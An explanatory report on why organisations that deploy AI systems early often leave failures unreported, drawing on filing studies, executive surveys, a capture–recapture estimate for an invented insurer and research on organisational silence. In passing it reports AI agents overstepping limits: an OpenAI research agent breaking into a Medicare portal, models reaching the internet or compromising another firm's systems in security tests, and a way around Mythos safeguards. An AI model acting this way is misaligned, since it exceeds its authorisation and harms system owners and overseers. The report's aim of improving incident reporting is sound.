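# Why deployment partners stay quiet about AI failures and how to change that

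## Who deployment partners are and where their reports get lost

A deployment partner is an organisation or invited tester that uses an AI system early or prominently, under an agreement with its developer. Partners include insurers, banks, hospitals, software companies, government departments and individual researchers. Developers benefit from these partnerships because their own pre-release tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures these tests miss to unplanned uses, deliberate attacks and behaviour that emerges only once the system is in use.

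A partner is therefore often the first to see a system go wrong. For the developer to learn of it, an employee has to notice the failure and mention it, managers have to let the information leave the organisation, and someone at the developer has to read and understand it. An authority or the public may eventually hear of it too.

### What partners receive and promise

An early-access tester gets a model before general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software, to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners would share up to $100 million in usage credits, use the model for defence, and tell one another what they learned "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised to report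 publicly within 90 days. These commitments concern flaws that the model finds in other software. The announcement mentions no duty to report the model's own failures, though the signed agreements may well contain one.

Individual researchers get less and have fewer obligations. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let safety researchers try forthcoming models, but only for safety research. The terms didn't require feedback, so people given access only to look for failures had no contractual duty to report them. OpenAI could use any feedback they did give without restriction, and could withdraw any feature without notice. Governments also test models early. PYMNTS (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give US officials access to models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

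A pilot customer tries a product, often an unfinished one, in its own daily work before committing to it. Duties to report vary widely. Everlaw, which sells legal software, may use a trial customer's feedback without paying for it, but under its reseller terms, firms that resell its early-access products "will provide" feedback. Anthropic's terms for schools leave feedback to the customer's sole discretion.

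A reference customer lets the developer cite it as evidence that the product works, usually in return for a discount or another benefit. A pilot customer can become one without a new contract. Once the customer consents in writing, the same Everlaw trial agreement allows the company to display the customer's name and logo and to arrange testimonials, public talks and press interviews. From then on, a failure at the customer also undermines the developer's advertising.

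Public bodies that run trials are in much the same position as pilot customers, except that auditors and parliaments can question them. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, examined how the federal health department looks for fraud in medical benefits. It compared the 3,779 cases of fraud and non-compliance identified in 2024–25 with eight potential cases that an AI model had helped to find. The low number doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed, but a private insurer with a similar result would have no auditor to publish it.

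### Failures, near misses and incidents

A failure is any case where the system does something its users or its developer would not accept, whether or not harm follows. For example, a claims assistant has failed if it answers an English letter in French, even if the clerk deletes the draft.

A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by luck. Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026) opens with a customer who asks whether storm damage to a building is covered, and an employee who has an AI system draft a reassuring reply. It would be a near miss if the draft wrongly promised cover and the employee spotted the mistake before sending it.

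An incident is a failure that has caused harm, loss or a breach of rules. Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died and read that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Air Canada argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and held the airline liable.

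Definitions of these terms vary. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" as the umbrella term, much as this report uses "failure". The choice of definition affects which cases are covered. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts near harm. They add that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted scheme does so for AI. This gap is especially relevant to partners, because an organisation whose staff check the system's output will probably see more near misses than incidents.

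### An invented insurer

In this invented case, an insurer uses an AI assistant to draft 40,000 claims letters a month. As a reference customer, the insurer pays a reduced price, and the developer's website displays its logo and a warm quotation from its head of claims. In 0.5% of the letters, or 200 a month, the assistant cites an exclusion that the relevant policy does not contain, such as one for water that seeps in slowly.

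The invented insurer's volume is modest by the standards of real insurers. Kell (2025) reports in *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* that the American insurer Allstate uses generative AI on the 50,000 messages it sends customers each day. Its claims agents still check the messages for accuracy but no longer write them, according to remarks by its chief information officer in InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says*. The invented insurer works the same way.

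All 200 letters are failures. A letter is a near miss if a claims handler corrects it before posting, or if the customer ignores it and gets paid anyway. If a customer reads the letter and gives up a valid claim, it is an incident.

### Four places where a report can stop

**The employee.** Suppose 100 handlers each check 400 letters a month and find, on average, two bad ones. Together they find about 200, but each handler sees only two, which look like occasional slips. The handler strikes out the false sentence and posts the letter. That is the proper way to do the job, but it leaves no record of the failure. Fear of blame, or a belief that speaking up is useless, can make reporting even less likely, but the failure can go unreported without either. Software will not reliably catch what employees don't report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people,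 not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

If a team leader collects twenty examples and sends them to senior managers, the head of claims, whose praise is on the developer's website, has to decide what to do with them. The lawyers see a written admission that the company misstated its customers' cover. The easiest response is to add a second check on every letter that mentions an exclusion. That may fix the problem for the insurer, but not for the developer's other customers.

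Companies can guard even harmless facts about their use of AI. After Allstate's executive described the AI-written messages to the press, the company's media team asked journalists to delete or alter several of the executive's statements, according to Futurism's *Claim Denied*. Those statements described ordinary use and no failures, so it seems unlikely that the company would be more willing to share a list of letters with errors.

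**The developer.** If the insurer does write, it may use the wrong address. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting AI flaws, consulted 49 experts, and found that developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report. Anthropic, for example, gives users one address for safety issues and has other channels for its own staff. An insurer would more naturally tell its account manager at the developer, who is paid to renew the contract.

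Reports also lack detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product the customer used to reach it, and the location. Most forms have a field only for the model's name. An engineer who receives the accurate but vague report "Your assistant makes up exclusions" may try a few prompts, see nothing wrong and close the ticket. Even a successful fix may stay private. In the same survey, the researchers found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors whose models could have the same flaw.

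**The authority and the public.** A recent Australian case shows how slowly news can move at this last stage, although the report there went from the developer to a public body. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the dates. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. The Prime Minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. These details are public only because a senator asked for the correspondence and a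 minister tabled it in parliament.

Some partners report problems directly to an authority, and the results can be hard to control. In June 2026 Amazon, whose cloud division was a Glasswing partner, told the US government that its researchers had found a possible way around the safeguards on a public version of Mythos. The government then restricted Anthropic's models. According to an account posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, Anthropic said that Amazon's warning appeared to have prompted the restrictions, and disputed how serious the finding was. After that, a partner who only wants to flag a problem may hesitate to report it.

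For the insurer, the fourth point depends mostly on how it classifies the failure. If its compliance team classifies the 200 letters as drafting errors, the insurance supervisor hears nothing. The customers who gave up their claims have no way of knowing that the exclusion was false.

### Why one report rarely serves everyone

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. It separates the question of who receives a report from the questions of which events to report and what happens afterwards. The insurer's case shows why the recipient matters.

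| Recipient | What they need to know | What the insurer would have to send |
|---|---|---|
| Its own managers | How large the problem is and how to stop it | The count of 200 in 40,000, the claims affected, the cost of a second check |
| The developer | How to reproduce the failure | Model, version and product; the instructions and policy text behind each draft; the false sentence |
| The insurance supervisor | Who lost money and whether the insurer has put it right | Valid claims refused or abandoned, payments made since, logs to check the account against |
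| Other insurers with the same assistant | Whether their own letters may be wrong | A description of the pattern and a quick way to test for it |
| The policyholder | Whether this particular letter was wrong | A plain correction and a way to reopen the claim |

These needs conflict. An engineer can use the claim files to reproduce the error, but the insurer may not give those files to its competitors. A supervisor wants evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, raised this problem with Anthropic about a set of security incidents. Anthropic had given an assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented them, but Casar objected that no outsider could judge that assurance as long as the company withheld the logs. Other users need far less information, but they depend on someone choosing to share it. American Banker's *Anthropic frees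 Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes small banks outside Glasswing that relied on JPMorganChase to pass on what the model found in software they all use.

The length of the form is another difficulty, because people who report flaws want a short form and people who receive the reports want a full one. A busy claims manager will fill in only a short form, if any. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared had between 7 and 53 fields.

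### Good reasons to keep a report private

Testers can have good reasons not to publish a failure. An unfinished product changes from week to week, and a failure seen in a preview may be gone before release. Publishing it could mislead buyers, who will never use the preview version, and could show rivals what the developer is building. Developers would probably also invite fewer outside testers if every early fault became news. These are reasons to delay publication, but they give the tester no reason to keep the fault from the developer.

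Personal data is a stronger constraint. A claims letter holds a name, an address and perhaps an account of an injury. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from disguised or pooled data, so removing the names may not be enough. But the insurer could report the 0.5% rate and the wording of the false exclusion without disclosing anyone's personal data.

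Publishing a security flaw early can itself cause harm, because attackers learn where to strike. For flaws still awaiting a fix, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing those details now. The wait for a fix can be long. According to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck.

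Deployment partners sometimes ask for secrecy themselves. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* reports that the first Glasswing terms kept findings inside the programme, and that a company spokesperson told the press partners had asked for this at the outset. The partners feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets themselves, according to Quartz (2026). The secrecy put everyone outside the programme at a disadvantage. In a letter included in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that a large hospital with access to the model should be free to warn smaller ones that run similar software. Anthropic loosened the terms that month, and partners may now tell regulators, industry bodies and the public, provided they leave time for a fix.

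A partner may also hold back a report because it doesn't know what caused the failure. A letter from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes security tests in which Anthropic's models reached the internet although their instructions stated that they had no access. Anthropic attributed this to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the outside firm involved, which had left the test environment connected. It isn't clear whether the model, the developer or the tester was responsible. Similarly, the insurer's false exclusion might come from the model or from an outdated policy document that its own staff loaded. A partner that accuses the developer too soon may be wrong, but waiting for certainty may take months, while 200 more letters go out each month. Under the European Commission's reporting template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the first report asks only for the likely cause, and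 the definitive cause can follow in the final report. The insurer could write in the first week, enclose the false sentence, and say that it does not yet know who is at fault.

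## Measuring how many failures go unreported

The invented insurer's 200 bad letters a month are an assumption. A real insurer would know only how many bad letters its staff had reported. Twelve reports in a month could mean that the assistant is reliable or that the staff keep quiet.

Researchers have tried to measure unreported failures from outside companies by checking whether incidents in the news appear in official filings and by surveying executives. Neither method captures a failure that a claims handler corrects and forgets. An organisation can estimate how many of those failures occur by searching for them twice and comparing the results.

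### Incidents in the news and in company filings

Companies listed on American stock markets must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and can be held liable if they mislead investors. Two studies from autumn 2026 searched these reports for traces of AI incidents that were already public.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026. They could tie 307 of them to one of 21 listed American companies. Most of the others involved private firms, unnamed actors or organisations they could not identify with confidence. For each of the 307, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event reports from the next 12 months and recorded the most specific passage they found.

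| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm involved in the event. The incidents that companies did describe had usually cost them a lot of money or led to legal trouble. Zillow, an online property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving unit. The filings identified none of the sample's 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors, the category closest to the insurer's false exclusions.

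These numbers look fairly solid for the incidents in the sample. For 40 incidents where their search had found at most a general warning, the researchers read every relevant filing and found no disclosure that the search had missed. The legal consequences category is the weakest because a second coder disagreed with all three classifications, so it is safer to rely on the four and treat seven as an upper limit. A few companies also dominate the sample, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the 307 incidents. Without the five companies that had the most incidents, the share with no specific disclosure falls from 97.7% to 92.5%.

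In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies had at least warned investors about the kinds of risk involved in AI incidents. They pooled 9,001 incidents from three public databases and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. A language model sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 risk types, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. The researchers had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents.

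In 950 of these cases, or half, the company disclosed the risk type neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing. In 845 it disclosed the type both before and after, in 99 only after, and in seven only before. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

That 1.7% is the figure to compare with Chincholikar and Chawla's 1.3%. The two are close, but they are not independent confirmations because both studies draw on the AI Incident Database. The 50% concerns warnings, which were matched to incidents generously. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning of false answers from its Bing chatbot. A stricter test would have put more than half of the incidents in the undisclosed group.

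Deployment partners gave less warning than developers did. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system, but in only 24% where they used another company's. They suggest that companies using AI may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI. There is too little evidence to conclude that partners are also worse at reporting actual incidents. In Chincholikar and Chawla's sample, two of the 14 incidents involving only a user of the system got a specific disclosure, compared with none of the 58 involving only its developer, but changing a single case can make that difference statistically insignificant.

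*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of more than 30,000 annual filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But companies seldom add a warning because of an incident of their own. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a risk type, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Even a well-publicised incident may change little in a company's filings. In April 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by manipulating Meta's AI support assistant. Meta had already warned investors about security weaknesses in its AI, and its next filing reworded that warning without adding anything about the risk.

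### Why a filing can lawfully leave a failure out

The SEC's rules require companies to disclose material risks. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's shares. American courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be. Harm to a customer counts only to the extent that it could become a cost to the company.

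Suppose the invented insurer is listed in the United States and takes in $2 billion a year. Each month, 50 policyholders read a false exclusion and give up valid claims worth $2,000 on average. The insurer then fails to pay $1.2 million a year that it owes, or 0.06% of its revenue. The loss is serious for the 600 policyholders affected each year, but an investor would hardly notice it. The same letters may become material if a regulator opens an investigation or the policyholders sue together. Size may also explain some of the gaps at the largest companies. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type before only eight of its 150 incidents, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a company.

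Neither study found that anyone had broken the law. Some database entries are allegations, and many of the events were probably immaterial. A company may also have described an event in an earnings call or a press release, which Chincholikar and Chawla did not check. Private investors generally can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though the SEC can still enforce the duty to disclose.

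Describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened is more dangerous. The SEC settled charges of this kind with Facebook, the publisher Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo, over misused data and security breaches. American appeals courts disagree about how broadly the principle applies. An insurer that corrects 200 letters a month while telling investors that its AI "could" make mistakes should probably ask its lawyers whether that wording is misleading. Clearer rules might help. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC define material AI incidents, with errors that require widespread customer remediation as one example.

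The two studies also leave out most failures that partners keep private, because their databases depend on news coverage. They measure whether companies confirm in filings what journalists have already found, so a partner that emails the developer on the day of a failure but tells investors nothing counts as silent. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC.

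Failures missing from the databases can surface quickly once people look for them. In the summer of 2026, safeguards in an OpenAI security evaluation failed to stop the company's models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

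### What executives admit in surveys

Executives acknowledge far more AI failures in surveys than their companies disclose in filings. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year. BSI, the British standards body, sells training and certification. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, adds that 47% of the businesses surveyed had a formal process for managing AI incidents.

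The year before, BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025) drew on two global polls of more than 850 senior business leaders. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *BSI warns of AI governance crisis* puts the share with such a process that year at 29%. More companies may now be ready to handle incidents, though the respondents may also have changed. The 75% is a share of organisations, so a company with one garbled summary counts the same as one with a thousand wrong decisions.

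IBM, which sells AI technology and consulting, ran two surveys in 2026. For one, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September at organisations with at least 1,000 staff in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 80% of the executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI policy in response. IBM's *Eight in Ten UK Businesses Struggle to Keep Pace with AI Governance* (2026) gives the United Kingdom figures as 80% and 35%. As Nordqvist points out, a company can fix a problem without rewriting its policy, so the other 60% may still have acted.

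For its other survey, IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April. Particle.news' *Enterprises Scale AI Faster Than Controls, IBM Study Says* reports an average of 54 incidents with AI agents per organisation in a year, 17% of them highly severe. Multiplied by 2,000, that makes about 108,000 incidents. Even if the executives exaggerated tenfold, their organisations would have had more incidents in one year than the three public databases gathered in over a decade. The comparison is rough because IBM's respondents may have counted events that harmed nobody, which the databases mostly exclude, but that difference seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

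Sinch, which sells communications software to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of their enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing AI agent after launch. In 16% of cases, they did so because nobody could work out what had gone wrong. Sinch also concluded that satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicts success better than governance does, but it sells such infrastructure and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

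A survey can reveal failures that a filing omits, because executives' answers are combined into percentages that customers and investors can't trace back to a company. The executive also doesn't have to describe the failure, admit liability or decide whether it was material. Some of the questions are even flattering, because a company whose incidents reach the board appears to have a working system for escalating them.

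But executives can report only what they know. In IBM's survey of technology executives, 70% said that their organisations deployed AI agents faster than the IT department could track them. If a claims handler deletes an AI's false sentence without telling anyone, the head of claims won't know to report it in a survey. Sponsors with something to sell may raise the percentages, while failures that staff don't report internally lower them, and the percentages alone don't show which effect is larger.

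### Estimating hidden failures from two lists

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake, also works for estimating the number of errors. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch are marked, the lake must hold many more than the biologists have seen.

The insurer needs two lists of bad letters from the same month. Suppose that staff reports yield 60, and a separate audit yields 40. Twelve letters appear on both lists. The audit thus shows what share of bad letters the staff report: they had reported 12 of the 40 that the auditors found, or 30%. If 30% is also their rate for bad letters in general, their 60 reports are 30% of the total, and the total is 200. In symbols, with *a* and *b* for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the overlap:

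*N* ≈ *a* × *b* / *m* = 60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different letters. So about 112 bad letters went out, or were quietly corrected, without appearing on either list.

Because the overlap is only 12, chance affects the estimate a good deal. A version of the formula adjusted for small samples gives 191, with a 95% range of roughly 117 to 265. The insurer can safely tell its board that staff reports miss a large part of the problem, but not that it has exactly 200 bad letters.

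The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a letter on one list is no more or less likely than other bad letters to be on the other. In practice, some errors are easier for everyone to spot. Suppose that 100 of the 200 bad letters contain a glaring error and 100 a subtle one. Staff report 50 of the glaring letters and 10 of the subtle ones, and the auditors find 30 and 10. On average, 15 glaring letters and one subtle letter will then be on both lists. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 16 = 150, which is too low. The error is usually in this direction, so the result is often best read as a minimum. The estimate omits any mistaken exclusion so plausible that neither staff nor auditors would question it.

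The estimate can also be too high. If auditors skip letters that staff have already reported, the overlap shrinks. With six shared letters instead of 12, the formula gives 400. The overlap also shrinks if the auditors read only posted letters, because handlers will have removed many of the false sentences by then. The insurer therefore has to keep the assistant's original drafts, numbered so that it can match the lists reliably. It should also confirm that every listed letter is really wrong, and withhold the staff reports from the auditors until they have finished.

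Auditors can check a sample instead of reading all 40,000 letters. If 5,000 letters mention an exclusion, the auditors can read a random quarter of those, or 1,250. Finding 40 bad letters in that sample suggests there are 160 among the 5,000. The two-list estimate is 200, and the auditors' own mistakes can account for the difference. About 15 of the 60 letters that staff reported should be in the sample by chance. If the auditors flagged only 12 of those 15, they missed a fifth of the bad letters they read, and 160 is about a fifth too low.

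The method would produce far too low an estimate if applied to the public databases, because they all draw on news coverage. A failure that makes headlines is likely to appear in several of them, while one that journalists never hear about can't appear in any, so the lists would overlap heavily.

### Why a rising count can be good news

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson encountered this problem when she compared eight nursing units in two hospitals for *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), using staff surveys about teamwork and leadership and six months of data on medication errors. Units whose staff rated their nurse managers more highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better teams to make fewer errors.

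Edmondson suspected that good teams had higher error counts because they were more willing to talk about mistakes, not because they made more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The units this researcher judged more open about mistakes tended to have higher error counts. In some of the less open units, nurses expected blame and kept errors to themselves.

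Edmondson's study shows that a manager who ranks teams by reported errors may end up punishing the honest ones. It does not prove that a high count means a safe ward, because the sample was only eight units and Edmondson could not observe how many errors each unit had made.

Sinch found a similar pattern with AI. 81% of the organisations with the most mature governance had withdrawn an AI agent, compared with 74% overall. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, said that advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner". That may be right, but they may also run more agents or use them for riskier work, and some may have tightened their governance only after a bad failure.

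The insurer can use its two lists to tell better reporting from worse performance. Suppose staff reports rise from 60 to 90 a month. The auditors repeat their work with the same effort, and 18 letters appear on both lists. If the audit still finds 40 bad letters, the estimated total is 90 × 40 / 18 = 200. The assistant is no worse, and staff now report 45% of its bad letters instead of 30%. If the audit finds 60, the estimate is 90 × 60 / 18 = 300. Staff still report 30%, and the assistant is making 50% more errors.

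Counts of reports also need to be adjusted for how much people use the system. If the insurer doubles its output to 80,000 letters and gets twice as many reports, the failure rate and the share of failures reported may both be unchanged. Public incident counts need the same adjustment. The OECD, whose monitor lists about 19,500 incidents and hazards from the news, observes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately while making up a smaller share of all AI news.

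### What a partner should track

The estimated share of failures that staff report is the most direct measure of silence, but an audit takes time, so a partner might run one only every few months. A partner can use four simpler measures between audits. The insurer's figures are again invented.

| Measure | How to calculate it | The insurer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sighting to notice | Median days from when an employee first sees a failure until the developer receives notice | 45 days |
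| Share of near misses | Near misses divided by all near misses and incidents that staff report | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Share of reports answered | Reports that get a substantive reply within 30 days, divided by all reports | 15 of 60, or 25% |
| Share first learned from outsiders | Incidents that a customer, journalist or authority raised first, divided by all known incidents | 4 of 10, or 40% |

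**Time to notice** should start when someone sees the failure, even if managers only confirm it weeks later. Otherwise a slow internal review makes the company look prompt. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect and document the breach, then at least another 29 to notify the agency. It helps to record the two delays separately, because better monitoring shortens the time to detection, while the time to notice depends on people deciding to speak. Unreported failures must stay in the calculation. If the insurer tells the developer about four failures within a week and never mentions six others, its median is not under a week, because more than half of its failures remain unreported.

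The share of near misses usually rises when staff catch problems earlier or become willing to report small ones, but it also rises if they stop reporting incidents that hurt customers. The insurer should therefore check the number of incidents against its complaints and its audit before treating a rise as an improvement.

**The share of reports answered** needs a strict definition of an answer. An automatic acknowledgement shouldn't count, but a reply such as "we can't reproduce this; please send the policy text" should. The insurer can calculate the share separately for managers' replies to staff and the developer's replies to the insurer. If managers answer nearly every report but the developer answers almost none, more staff training won't help.

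**The share of failures learned from outsiders** shows how often the organisation's own reporting came too late. A low figure is encouraging only if outsiders can notice the failure. Policyholders who are wrongly told that their policy excludes a claim, and believe it, don't complain, so the insurer could record a share of zero while dozens of them give up valid claims. Calling a random sample of customers who abandoned their claims would be a better check than waiting for complaints.

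A developer can compare reporting rates across its customers, which no single partner can do. If fifty insurers use the same assistant, the developer can divide the number of failures each insurer reports by the number of letters it drafts. An insurer with heavy use and no reports may have cleaner policy documents than the others, or its staff may not be reporting. The developer can offer to audit a sample of that insurer's drafts to find out. The developer shouldn't reward an insurer for a low rate, and the insurer shouldn't pay its team leaders a bonus for one, because the easiest way to earn either is to stop recording failures.

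## Getting staff to report failures inside the partner organisation

According to the invented insurer's first audit, staff report only about 30% of the assistant's bad letters. They may have missed some of the others, but a handler who spots a false exclusion can also correct it and tell no one. When staff widely withhold information about problems at work, researchers call it organisational silence. They studied it in hospitals, offices and software projects long before generative AI, and much of what they found applies to AI pilots.

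### How managers produce silence

*Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) tries to explain why whole workforces keep quiet, starting with senior managers. Most people dislike criticism, and managers tend to find it least credible and most threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees mainly look after themselves, that senior management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

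These managers take decisions centrally, give staff few ways to comment and seldom run surveys, because they expect to learn little from them. They also discourage criticism in everyday conversation. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the model, Morrison and Milliken give the example of employees who object to a planned change. Managers may assume that these employees feel threatened by the change or don't understand it, and never consider that the plan might be bad.

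Employees discuss what they see and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They may exaggerate the danger, because a rumour that a colleague missed a promotion for criticising a plan can spread whether or not it is true. Managers hear no complaints and take the silence for agreement. Employees who feel shut out become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

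Morrison and Milliken built this model from earlier research and did not test it as a whole. Morrison and two colleagues later tested part of it in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of them of healthcare workers. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that people who felt powerless withheld more, but that this effect was much weaker if they thought their supervisor was open to input.

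### What employees say they fear

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Of these, 34 (85%) had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The figure includes people who had kept quiet only once, so it doesn't show how often employees stay silent. About half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up. But 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it, the category of concern closest to AI failures.

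The interviewees could give several reasons. The right-hand column shows what an invented claims handler might think in each case.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees | The handler's version |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience or junior position | 32.5% | "I only started in June. Maybe the exclusion is real." |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% | "They'll say I'm against the assistant." |
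| Hierarchy or unsupportive culture | 30% | "Handlers don't write to the head of claims." |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% | "My team leader lobbied for this system." |
| Belief that it would change nothing | 25% | "Nobody answered my last report." |
| Fear of punishment | 22.5% | "My review is next month." |
| Concern for someone else | 20% | "A friend of mine posted that letter." |
| Poor relationship with the supervisor | 20% | "We hardly talk." |

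Milliken and colleagues argue that being labelled a "troublemaker" can do lasting damage. Co-workers trust and cooperate with the employee less, which makes the job harder to do well and promotion less likely. Silence can therefore be a sensible choice for the employee even when it harms the organisation. It is also often shared. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that co-workers knew about the same issue and felt uncomfortable raising it too. An employee of an electronics firm said that all his colleagues were frustrated with a faulty system, but "nobody in Texas is responding".

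The participants were 40 fairly young volunteers, all part-time business students at one American university, and they relied on memory. The sample is too small to rank the reasons by percentage, since the difference between 30% and 22.5% is only three people.

Some employees keep quiet without feeling afraid. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, to identify unspoken rules that people follow at work. Employees assume that the boss will take criticism of a process personally, that they need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers as saying that speaking up can seem risky simply because it feels "wrong or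 out of place". Even a friendly manager may therefore hear nothing. The rule about data and solutions could be especially hard to meet with AI failures, because a claims handler can rarely explain why the assistant invented a policy exclusion.

### Experiments with bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even to strangers. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment that the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser designed to isolate this reluctance from other influences, such as the messenger's relationship with the recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for the messenger. They named the reluctance the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages".

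*Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) calls the basic finding robust. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes a later experiment with 309 participants, who had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news, whatever the channel, and seemed more worried about distressing the recipient than about how they would look. The effect was more limited in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, for which researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. Finders returned more postcards with good news than with bad, but only if the message was important, and not in Madrid.

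Software projects are closer to an AI pilot, but the evidence from them has replicated less well. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) varied how much damage an unreported problem would cause and how much wrongdoing it involved, then measured people's reluctance to report it inside and outside the organisation. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment almost exactly. As in the original, people who thought the problem ought to be reported felt more responsible for reporting it, but only to someone inside the organisation. Wrongdoing had no significant effect on their sense of responsibility. However, people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, the reverse of the 2001 result.

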